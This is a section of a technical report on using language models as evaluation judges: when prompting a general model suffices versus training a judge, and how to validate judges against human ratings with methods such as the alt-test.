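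Prompted models have since improved a good deal. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists mark the errors in each of 600 translations from English into Russian. They used two sets of marks as answer keys and the third to measure expert performance, which came to an F1 of 45.5. GPT-5.4 scored 48.7 with a single prompt, and a combination of three models scored 52.1 at roughly a twentieth of the cost of expert annotation. GPT-5.4 scored only 31.3 with the older GEMBA-MQM prompt.

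Much of the improvement therefore came from the prompt. In tests with GPT-5.2, adding short examples to the definitions of the error types raised F1 from 31.2 to 39.3. Adding worked examples from WMT's ordinary annotations then lowered it to 37.0, while examples that several experts had agreed on raised it. *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) selects error types separately for each translation, because a narrow list can miss real errors and a broad list often adds false ones.

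Popov and colleagues gave full credit for any overlap, which Perrella and colleagues found favours long marks, but Popov's team also checked their results with other measures. More than half of the errors marked by their best system matched nothing in the answer key. The same was true of the expert's marks, so many of the unmatched marks may be real errors that the other experts missed or thought too small to mark. The system was still worse than the expert at choosing the better of two translations by MQM score (69.3% against 75.3%). That choice depends on the severity of errors as well as their location, and labelling a single minor error as major can reverse it.

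## When prompting is enough and when training a judge pays

Prompting a strong general model needs no training data, and with a good prompt the model can now find translation errors about as well as an expert. A developer therefore needs a particular reason to train a judge instead. The usual reasons are that only a small model is available, the prompted model's verdicts are inconsistent, people have already labelled examples of a specialised criterion, prompting costs too much, or the provider may change its model. Some of these reasons have stronger evidence than others, and training is not always the best remedy.

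### Small models

Small models gain the most from training. FlanT5-3B could compare summaries but was almost useless at scoring them, and small models from 2024 still had trouble judging. For CompassJudger-2, Zhang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 in the same way. Over four benchmarks, the 7B model's average rose from 57.3% to 72.1%, but the 32B model's rose only from 70.9% to 73.3%, and its results got slightly worse on two of them. About two-thirds of the 7B model's gain came from just one of the four benchmarks, JudgeBench.

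### Consistency

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test called SAGE that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. If $y_{ij}$ is 1 when answer $i$ wins, 0 for a tie and −1 when it loses, the inconsistency for one question is the share of pairs whose verdict fails to reverse when the answers swap places:

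$$\text{IPI} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j}\big[\,y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}\,\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the easy version of the test, the six answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. Lower figures are better.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.530 | 0.687 |
| M-Prometheus-3B, trained from it | 0.245 | 0.490 |
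| JudgeLRM-3B, trained from it | 0.515 | 0.757 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 0.221 | 0.573 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B, trained from it | 0.125 | 0.440 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 0.126 | 0.388 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.072 | 0.250 |

Training Qwen2.5-3B into M-Prometheus more than halved its inconsistency on the easy questions. Training helped less on the hard questions, and JudgeLRM-3B got worse on them. Feng and colleagues suspect that this small model overfitted to flaws in its training data.

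The last two rows weaken the case for training. Qwen3-4B, a newer general model with no judge training, was more consistent than M-Prometheus-3B on both versions and did better than Skywork-Critic on the hard one. A developer limited to small models should therefore try a recent one before collecting training data.

Better prompting also helps. When Feng and colleagues had a judge write a rubric once for each question and use it for every pair, inconsistency fell by 16.1%. Combining several models' verdicts usually helped a little, but having copies of a model debate each other usually made things worse.

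SAGE also counts how many verdicts would have to change before all the answers fit into one ranking. This count adds little information because most of it comes from inconsistent pairs, each of which needs at least one change. For Qwen2.5-3B on the easy questions, these pairs account for about 7.95 of the 8.13 changes needed. The model's contradictions came almost entirely from the order in which the answers were shown, rather than from cycles.

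Across 13 general models, those that judged less consistently tended to have higher error rates on RewardBench 2, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89 between inconsistency and error rate. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, however, since a judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect consistency score.

### Specialised criteria with human labels

Translation is the best test of whether human labels justify training a judge, because translators have rated machine output for WMT for many years. MetricX-25, by Juraska and colleagues, is built on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, is trained on ratings collected between 2015 and 2023, and outputs only a score.

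At WMT's 2025 competition, the organisers compared such trained metrics with general models given a plain prompt, without examples or a reference translation. The table shows some of Lavie et al.'s results for 14 language pairs. "Ranking systems" measures how well a method agrees with people on which of two translation systems is better, taking into account how certain the difference is. "Single segments" measures how often it ranks two translations of the same passage the same way people do.

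| Method | Type | Reference | Ranking systems | Single segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 (GPT-4.1 mini) | Prompted | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| TASER-Ref (o3) | Prompted | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted | No | 0.663 | 0.269 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Trained | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Trained | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
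| COMET-22 | Trained | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding similarity | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |

Strong prompted models were clearly better than the trained metrics at ranking systems. On single segments, the trained metrics beat models given a plain prompt, but not models with better prompting. GEMBA-v2, which uses a smaller version of GPT-4.1 and a more elaborate prompt, did slightly better than the trained metric that also works without a reference. Tied scores may partly explain why the plain prompt did worse on segments.

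There is another reason to be cautious about the segment results. YiSi-1, which only compares the translation's embeddings with those of the reference, scored highest, and Lavie et al. could not fully explain why. Their control metric, which used only the translation, without the source or a reference, scored 0.494, higher than GPT-4.1. A method can evidently do fairly well on this test without checking whether the translation is correct.

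Trained metrics may also overrate translation systems that developers improved using those metrics. On a selection of systems meant to reduce this effect, COMET-22's agreement on ranking rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while TASER-Ref's barely changed.

One team's entries show the same trade-off between ranking systems and judging single segments. *Nvidia-Nemo’s WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submission* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on earlier WMT data, scoring a document sentence by sentence with a trained metric was more reliable across languages than giving a prompted model the whole document. In the 2025 results, the team's trained entry did better on single segments (0.509 against 0.391), but their prompted entry, which judged several translations together, did better at ranking systems (0.737 against 0.654).

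The strongest evidence now favours prompting for locating errors, though neither approach did well in 2025. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) puts the best WMT25 systems at 9% to 13% F1, measured by characters, and human annotators at 47%. In the test by Popov and colleagues, which used a more generous measure, the trained xCOMET-XXL scored 24.3, half of GPT-5.4's 48.7. Part of this gap comes from how the annotators marked errors. WMT's human annotations scored only 20.6 against the more detailed marks in this test, so a metric trained on sparser marks was at a disadvantage.

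### Running cost and changing models

Prompting is cheap at moderate volumes. Feng and colleagues estimate that a full run of SAGE, which takes 19,500 judgements, costs under $7 with an inexpensive commercial model. Running Popov and colleagues' prompt on 10,000 translations cost $20 with Gemini 3 Flash, $85 with GPT-5.4 and $385 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who finds prompting too expensive may therefore only need to switch to a cheaper model.

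A provider's updates can cause more trouble than its prices. Popov and colleagues name silent updates and retired versions as a risk. They didn't measure the effect of a silent update, but they did run the same prompt on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Recall rose from 42.4% to 51.5% with the newer version and precision fell from 49.9% to 46.2%, which implies that it marked roughly 30% more errors. If a company switched versions mid-project, its translations would appear to get worse even if they hadn't changed.

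This is an argument for controlling the model, but a developer can do that without training it, by downloading an open general model and continuing to use the same copy. But the open models in Popov and colleagues' test were weaker, and the best of them, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 41.5 for locating errors.

### Trained judges outside their own tests

The main evidence against trained judges comes from *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), which ran each of four judges from 2023 on the others' tests. The first three columns show the percentage of correct verdicts on pairs, and the last shows the Pearson correlation with scores for single answers. Prometheus was trained to score one answer at a time, so for pairs it scored both answers, and the answer with the higher score counted as its choice.

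| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

On its own test, Prometheus beat GPT-4, and its correlation was more than twice JudgeLM's. But when Huang and colleagues asked Prometheus to choose directly between two answers on JudgeLM's test, its accuracy was only 24.6%. The trained judges also did poorly on conversations with more than one turn. Their accuracy on MT-Bench was 49% to 55%, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

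These comparisons depend partly on who labelled the tests. GPT-4 labelled the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, which favours both GPT-4 and the judges trained on its labels. The Prometheus labels must come from an earlier version of GPT-4 than the one Huang and colleagues tested, because OpenAI released that version after the Prometheus paper appeared. The figures of 0.864 and 0.742 therefore show that Prometheus predicted the earlier version's scores better than the later version did, not which judge is closer to people's judgements. People labelled the PandaLM and Auto-J tests, where GPT-4 was ahead of Auto-J by only 3 to 4 points.

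LLMBar gives stronger evidence of a weakness in trained judges. Each of its pairs has one answer that follows the instruction and one that does not, and in four of its five sets the wrong answer looks better, for instance because it is longer or more fluent. The instruction might ask for a one-sentence summary of the Harwick article, and the judge would have to choose between a plain sentence and an elegant paragraph. All four trained judges scored below 50%, the level of guessing, on each of these four sets. On one of them, Neighbor, JudgeLM-7B was right on 23.1% of pairs and GPT-4 on 64.2%. The trained judges had apparently learned to reward an answer's appearance, which would have worked well enough on their own tests.

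The trained judges were also worse than GPT-4 at judging single criteria. When judging summaries that might contain invented facts, Auto-J was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 72.0% for GPT-4.

### Are trained judges only classifiers?

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a language model into a *task-specific classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into the categories it has learned but can no longer follow new instructions. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, which can't write text and is about one-twentieth the size of JudgeLM-7B, on each judge's training data. DeBERTa scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, compared with JudgeLM's 82.4%, and 0.835 on Prometheus's test. It scored only 31.7% on Auto-J's test, probably because many of the examples were too long for it.

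The models' errors also support this conclusion. On JudgeLM's test, DeBERTa and a version of Vicuna trained on the same data each had an F1 of about 70 against the correct labels but 83 against each other, so they must have made many of the same mistakes.

The evidence that trained judges ignore instructions is weaker. Asking JudgeLM to reason before its verdict changed almost nothing, because it kept to its usual format, while the same request raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 3 to 6 points. Worked examples lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%, but they also lowered the accuracy of GPT-4, a prompted judge, from 75.8% to 64.9%. Huang and colleagues also report that Auto-J did about as well with its original prompt as with one written for the criterion. This was true for invented facts and toxic language, but on a safety test the specific prompt raised its accuracy from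 71.8% to 86.9%, so Auto-J could evidently still use some instructions.

The conclusion therefore applies to judges trained on one task with one prompt, not to fine-tuning in general. Zhang and colleagues mixed ordinary instructions into CompassJudger-2's training data and tested the judge on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions. The 7B judge scored 74.5%, slightly above the 73.2% of the model it was trained from. RISE-Judge, another judge trained from the same model, scored only 44.2%.

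A judge that is only a classifier is also fine when the task never changes. Someone who only needs to flag unsupported statements in one kind of summary, and has thousands of labelled examples, may be better off with a small model like DeBERTa than with a trained judge that writes explanations.

### Newer judges beside larger general models

Since the judges in Huang and colleagues' study date from 2023, more recent comparisons matter more for a choice made now. These are CompassJudger-2's results beside those of two much larger general models, in percent:

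| Judge | JudgerBenchV2 | JudgeBench | RMB | RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-2, 7B | 60.5 | 63.1 | 73.9 | 91.0 | 72.1 |
| CompassJudger-2, 32B | 62.2 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 61.4 | 66.0 | 75.6 | 84.7 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 64.4 | 59.7 | 78.2 | 85.2 | 71.9 |

The 7B judge was behind Qwen3-235B, a general model more than 30 times its size, on three of the four benchmarks. It caught up on average only because of RewardBench, which Zhang and colleagues describe as outdated and prone to overfitting. JudgerBenchV2 has the opposite problem of favoring general models, because its labels come from a majority vote of three of them, including the two in the table.

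In both the older study and the newer evidence, trained judges do best on tests that resemble their training data, and strong general models vary less from test to test. But a trained 7B judge can now come close to a large general model on several benchmarks at once.

### How long a trained judge lasts

A trained judge stays fixed while the models it evaluates improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using maths problems and multiple-choice questions with known answers. They sorted the models that wrote the answers into a weak group, mostly older and smaller, and a strong group. On the maths problems, the weak models were right 17% to 26% of the time and the strong ones 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model. They trained three base models as judges, using ordinary fine-tuning,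 DPO or both.

*Newer generators.* On the maths problems, every judge trained on the weak models' answers did worse on the strong models' answers than on the weak models'. Greater difficulty can't easily explain this, since nearly all the judges trained on the strong models' answers did better on those than on the weak models' answers. Retraining on the strong models' answers always helped. The gains were small with ordinary fine-tuning but reached 7.6 points with DPO for the largest judge (24 billion parameters).

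Judges trained on answers from newer, stronger models were nearly as good at judging answers from older, weaker models as judges trained on those older answers, and some trained with DPO were better. A developer can therefore usually replace an old judge with a retrained one without losing much accuracy on older systems. Continuing to train the old judge on new answers also worked, and for two of the three base models it was almost as good as starting again.

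Nearly all the judges did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions they had seen in training. Ordinary fine-tuning usually led to the smallest drops, and the largest model had the biggest ones. A developer whose test questions stay the same should train the judge on those questions, with different answers. If the questions change, a test on familiar questions will overstate the judge's accuracy.

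These experiments simulate the passage of time using models that differ in both age and size, and they cover only questions with a correct answer. A judge of style or coherence may become outdated at a different rate.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger model

A developer can also use a trained judge for easy cases and a prompted model for the rest. In Huang and colleagues' version, *CascadedEval*, the local judge evaluates everything, and the half of the cases on which it is least confident go to GPT-4. The measure of confidence is the entropy of the judge's token probabilities, averaged over the $T$ tokens of its output:

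$$\text{SE} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p(y_t = v)\,\log p(y_t = v)$$

Here $v$ runs over every token the model could write at position $t$. Suppose the output is a single token, A or B. If the judge gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.20. If it gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.67, so this case would go to GPT-4 first. A calibrated version subtracts the entropy of the model as it was before judge training, to isolate the confidence that comes from the training.

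With JudgeLM as the local judge, the cascade sent half the cases to GPT-4, chosen by confidence. Average accuracy over four tests was 77.5%, compared with 69.7% for JudgeLM alone and 78.9% for GPT-4 alone. Sending a random half to GPT-4 would have given about 74.3%, so choosing cases by confidence added about 3 points.

The saving is somewhat less than half because the local judge has to run on every case. The calibrated measure also requires running the original model, which hardly seems worthwhile. When Huang and colleagues checked JudgeLM's accuracy on the half of cases it was most confident about, the plain and calibrated measures were each better on two of the four tests.

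A cascade can't catch mistakes that the local judge makes with confidence. The tests of CascadedEval did not include LLMBar, where the trained judges often preferred the wrong answer and may have done so confidently. A developer could guard against such mistakes by also sending a random sample of the confident cases to the stronger model.

### Choosing an approach

| Situation | Suggested choice | Reason |
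|---|---|---|
| The task or criteria are still changing | Prompt a strong general model | A new criterion needs only a new prompt |
| The aim is to rank whole systems | Prompt a strong general model | Prompted models led trained metrics at WMT25 |
| The aim is to score single texts | Test a good prompt against a trained judge | Results were close and depended on the prompt |
| Only a small model can be used | Try the newest small models, then consider training | A newer base model can help more than training |
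| Results must stay comparable for years | Keep a fixed copy of an open model | A provider can change or retire its model |
| The task is fixed, there are thousands of labels and the volume is high | Train a judge, or a small classifier if scores are enough | Training works best on familiar tasks |
| A trained judge meets some unfamiliar cases | Send its uncertain cases to a stronger model | This recovers most of the lost accuracy |
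| The systems being judged have improved | Retrain the judge on their recent output | Old judges do worse on newer systems |

To illustrate the costs, suppose a company wants to score one million translations a year. The prices for prompting and human labels come from Popov and colleagues. The trained judge is a 7B model that runs at the speed reported for JudgeLM, on processors assumed to rent for $2 an hour. It is trained on 5,000 translations, labelled either by professional linguists at $4.89 each or by fluent speakers without translation training at $0.65 each.

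| Option | Labels for training | Running cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | None | $8,500 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | None | $2,000 |
| Trained judge, scores only | $3,250 or $24,460 | $160 |
| Trained judge, with explanations | $3,250 or $24,460 | $2,670 |
| Trained judge, with half the cases sent to GPT-5.4 | $3,250 or $24,460 | $4,410 |

With the cheaper labels, a judge that outputs only scores would pay for itself in about 5 months compared with GPT-5.4 and 21 months compared with Gemini 3 Flash. With the professional labels, it would take nearly 3 years and 13 years, respectively. A judge that writes explanations would never pay for itself compared with Gemini 3 Flash, which already lists the errors for that price. These figures leave out the developers' time, the computing cost of training, and the human labels needed to check any of the options. If the company also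 had to buy 5,000 of the cheaper labels every year to keep the scores-only judge up to date, that judge would cost $3,410 a year, less than GPT-5.4 but more than Gemini 3 Flash.

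## Checking a judge against human ratings

Published results can't tell a developer how well a judge will work on the developer's own texts. Finding out takes human ratings, though usually not many:

1. *Draw a sample that resembles real use.* It should come from the same kinds of source and the same systems, with the usual share of bad outputs. Texts that helped to write the prompt or train the judge don't belong in it, because the judge will probably do better on them than on new ones.
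2. *Have at least three people rate each text.* They should work separately. Once raters have seen each other's scores, as the *SummEval* experts had by their second round, their agreement is hard to interpret.
3. *Measure how far people agree with one another*, using a chance-corrected measure such as Krippendorff's alpha. If they barely agree, the definition of the criterion probably needs work before anyone tests a judge on it.
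4. *Compare the judge with people separately for each criterion.* A correlation is enough if the judge will only rank texts. If it will apply a pass mark, the developer also needs to know how often it passes the same texts as people do.

Many researchers skip the comparison even when they have the data for it. Yang and colleagues surveyed papers on text generation and found 433 that used both a model judge and human evaluation. Only 254 of these (59%) compared the two. In 76% of the other 179, people and the judge had evaluated at least one criterion in common, so a comparison was probably possible.

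The survey's results by criterion come from a much smaller set of 70 papers, which researchers read by hand because the automatic extraction had lost most of the tables. The median correlation between judges and people was moderately high for overall quality, but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence, with large differences between papers. Judges also matched people poorly on whether a text was useful for its task.

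Current models rarely write ungrammatical text, so most outputs deserve a high fluency score and the differences between them are small. People may disagree about those differences too, so a judge's fluency scores can correlate poorly with human ratings even if the judge recognises bad grammar. Still, a judge that does well on overall quality needs a separate check on each criterion.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

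A correlation of 0.5 may be poor on a task where people agree closely and excellent on one where they don't. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask a more practical question: does the judge represent a group of raters as well as one of its own members does? Their test, the *alt-test*, has five steps:

1. Leave out one rater, $j$.
2. For each text, measure how far the judge's score is from the scores of the remaining raters, and how far rater $j$'s score is from them. For numerical scores, the distance is the root mean square of the differences.
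3. Compute $\rho_j^f$, the share of texts on which the judge is at least as close as rater $j$, and $\rho_j^h$, the share on which rater $j$ is at least as close as the judge. A tie counts towards both.
4. Test whether $\rho_j^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho_j^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. If it is, the judge wins against rater $j$.
5. Repeat this for every rater. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

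Suppose three people rate Harwick summary C for consistency as 2, 2 and 3, and the judge gives it a 2. With the third rater left out, the remaining scores are both 2. The judge is closer to them, at a distance of 0 against the rater's 1. With the first rater left out, the remaining scores are 2 and 3, and the judge and that rater tie because both gave a 2.

The test statistic for $n$ texts is

$$t_j = \frac{(\rho_j^h - \rho_j^f) - \varepsilon}{s_j/\sqrt{n}}$$

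where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the result on each text (1 if the rater is closer, 0 for a tie and −1 if the judge is closer). Suppose that the three people rate 100 summaries and that $\varepsilon$ is 0.15.

| Rater left out | Judge closer | Tie | Rater closer | $\rho_j^f$ | $\rho_j^h$ | p-value | Judge wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 52 | 22 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.004 | Yes |
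| 2 | 24 | 53 | 23 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.011 | Yes |
| 3 | 15 | 58 | 27 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.32 | No |

Because there are three tests, a correction replaces the usual limit of 0.05 with stricter limits of 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027 for the smallest, middle and largest p-values. The judge wins against two of the three raters and passes. With three raters, the winning rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a judge has to win against at least two to pass. For comparing several judges, Calderon and colleagues recommend the average of the $\rho_j^f$ values, which is less coarse than the winning rate. Here the average is 0.76.

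The result depends heavily on the allowance. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.10, the same judge would win against none of the raters. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves more. On their data, nearly every model passed with an allowance above 0.3, and all of them failed below 0.05 on every dataset but one. A judge that passes is therefore an acceptable cheap substitute for another rater, but not necessarily a better one.

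They ran the test on ten datasets using 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with no examples in the prompt. Two of the six models could not process images, so they have no results for two of the datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB-S | Infer the star rating of a restaurant review | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Label the sentiment of a restaurant review | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
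| Framing | Answer questions about how climate articles frame their subject | 4 trained | 5 of 6 |
| Lesion | Score features of skin lesions in images | 6 trained | 2 of 4 |
| WAX | Name the relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Assess the emotional support in replies to queer teenagers | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts | Rate the quality of prompts | 13 trained | 2 of 6 |
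| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |
| MT-Bench | Choose the better of two conversations | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| *SummEval* | Rate summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |

The models did worst on the three datasets closest to this report's subject, in which people evaluated replies, conversations or summaries. They passed in only 2 of 18 cases, even with the most generous allowance. Adding four rated examples to the prompt helped. In repeated samples of three raters and 100 texts, two models then beat more than half of the *SummEval* raters on average, leaving MT-Bench as the only dataset on which no model passed.

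*SummEval* also exposed a weakness of the test. Mistral-7B had the lowest Pearson correlation with people (0.12) but the highest average $\rho_j^f$ (0.62). Its average was high because of the consistency criterion, on which people gave 89% of the summaries a 5. Mistral gave 5s about as often, while the other models did so only about 30% of the time. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would pass on this criterion even though it couldn't tell good summaries from bad ones.

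Calderon and colleagues correct for this imbalance by weighting each text by the inverse of the share of texts with the same majority rating. If 89 of 100 summaries have a majority rating of 5 and 7 have a 2, each of the 89 gets a weight of 1.12 and each of the 7 gets 14.3. The judge then has to do well on the few bad summaries, which are usually the ones a developer wants to find.

A judge can also pass because the human raters were careless, so a report of the result should include how well the raters agreed with each other. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 texts are usually enough with an allowance of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with an allowance of 0.1.

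### A version for scattered ratings

The alt-test compares the judge with individual raters, each of whom should rate at least 30 texts. But crowdsourced ratings often come from many people who rate only a few texts each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces single ratings instead of whole raters. It draws three human ratings for each text, swaps one at random for the judge's, and measures Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap. It repeats this on 300 random resamples of the texts. By default, the judge passes if disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples.

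On *SummEval*, the experts' ratings alone had an average alpha of 0.60. Their disagreement was 0.40, so a model could lower alpha by at most 0.04, to 0.56, and still pass. Swapping in ratings from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.65, which suggests that the model agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other. Ratings from GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54, so that model failed.

Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). They passed in 95 (47%) when each model used the best of up to five prompting methods, although some of the extra passes may be luck. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on the restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness where people agreed almost perfectly (alpha 0.90).

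One dataset, a set of images, has known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the right judges pass the test. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

### When several ratings are defensible

Summary B of the Harwick article gives the reason for the closure as "the supports have rusted". A careful rater might give it a 4 for consistency if they take this to mean all the supports, or a 5 if they take it to mean some of them. If two of three raters choose 4, a comparison with the majority counts a judge's 5 as an error. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, draw on research into this problem, called *rating indeterminacy*, to point out that a judge isn't always wrong when it disagrees with human raters.

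A developer can often remove the ambiguity by rewriting the definition, for example by stating whether a vague phrase counts as an error. Where that isn't possible, raters can mark every score they would accept, and the judge is wrong only if it gives a score they didn't mark. Keeping the individual ratings also helps, since a majority vote doesn't show how close the decision was.

Sometimes groups of people disagree with each other, as with offensive language. Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group of raters with different views. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed their test, but one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. So a judge can pass while representing only the majority. They suggest testing the judge against each group separately, which requires at least three ratings per text from each group. Without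 group labels, a developer can use a stricter version of the test, which a judge also fails if it makes the ratings much more alike than people's ratings are.

When people hardly agree with each other, comparing a judge with them means little. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass the test once people's alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs had a lower alpha than that.

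### Why a high correlation can mislead

Developers often use a judge to compare two versions of the same model that may be almost equally good, but the studies that established the judge's reliability usually included both very good and very bad models. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) measured how much this difference matters for eight automatic evaluation methods, most of them based on model judges. They used Chatbot Arena's ranking by human votes as the standard and, as Deutsch and colleagues had done for ROUGE, recomputed Kendall's tau using only pairs of models with similar automatic scores.

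| Method | All pairs | Less than 10 points apart | Less than 5 points | Less than 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.869 | 0.730 | 0.517 | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.763 | 0.616 | 0.319 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.207 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.555 | 0.076 |

Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.869 means the method orders about 93% of pairs as people do. A tau of 0.196 means it does so for about 60%, not much better than chance. Recent papers typically report improvements of about 2 points on these benchmarks, so many of them may not be real. MT-Bench has the same problem. Papers typically report gains of about 0.5 on its 10-point scale, and its tau for pairs that close was 0.349, compared with 0.788 overall.

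Part of the drop is unavoidable. When two models are nearly equal, people's votes don't reliably settle their order either, so even a perfect judge would disagree with the human ranking on some of these pairs. Xu and colleagues also had few close pairs for some methods. Still, the benchmark's high overall correlation isn't enough reason for a developer to treat a 2-point gain as evidence of progress.

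The choice of opponent adds to the problem. If AlpacaEval's fixed reference model is much stronger than two other models, it beats both nearly every time, so the results barely separate them. Even with human votes in place of a judge, rankings based on a single reference model had a tau of only 0.40 to 0.58 with the full Chatbot Arena ranking. WildBench, which averages results against three reference models, had a tau of 0.455 for pairs of models less than 2 points apart, while none of the three references alone gave a tau above 0. But this averaging takes three times as many comparisons, and when Xu and colleagues spread AlpacaEval's usual number of comparisons over several references, the results did not consistently improve.

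A judge can rank systems well and still judge single texts poorly, because its errors cancel out in the averages. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which concerns judges of search results, therefore recommends measuring agreement on individual labels as well. An average over all texts can also hide a kind of task that the judge handles poorly. Usami and colleagues tested a judge on 485 pairs of answers, and it chose the better answer often enough to pass their overall threshold. But with a strict prompt, it chose correctly on only 58 of the 154 pairs about following precise instructions (counting ties as misses).

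Agreement among several judges is no substitute for human ratings. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) finds that judges can agree because they give higher scores to the same surface features, and that giving them the same rubric structure can inflate their agreement further.

### Changing only the meaning or only the style

Agreement with human ratings may not show what a judge is responding to. If the longer summaries in a sample are usually the better ones, a judge that responds only to length will agree with people. A developer can separate length from quality by editing texts so that only one of them changes. Harwick summaries A and C already test how the judge responds to a change of meaning. Rewording A without changing any facts would test how it responds to style, and should not change A's score.

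Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure both reactions. If $J(x)$ is the judge's verdict on text $x$ and $T$ is an edit, then

$$S = P\big(J(x) = J(Tx)\big) \text{ for edits that keep the meaning}$$

$$R = P\big(J(x) \neq J(Tx)\big) \text{ for edits that change the correct verdict}$$

A developer needs both $S$ and $R$. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has a perfect $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has an $S$ of 0 and an $R$ of 1. Both judges are useless, but averaging $S$ and $R$ would give each of them 0.5.

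Chen and colleagues tested how well seven judges in four domains detect scientific claims that go further than their evidence. They used seven kinds of edit that change the meaning and five that change only the style. People decided which edits made a claim overreach, so the test did not depend on another model's output. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers applied the cut-off between verdicts themselves, which let them compare judges at similar levels of $S$.

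The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Some of the missed edits may have lowered the score, but not past the cut-off. Even so, checking only style edits would have made these judges look excellent.

All seven judges were also more sensitive to overstated scope than to overstated strength, by 12.1 percentage points on average. If a claim says that a method may improve predictions in one river basin, extending it to all basins overstates its scope, while replacing "may improve" with "substantially improves" overstates its strength.

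The same paper gives another reason to doubt agreement with existing labels as a test of a judge. Simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length, reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge can therefore match well over half of those votes without understanding the answers. The votes aren't necessarily wrong, since people may have good reasons to prefer longer or better organised answers.

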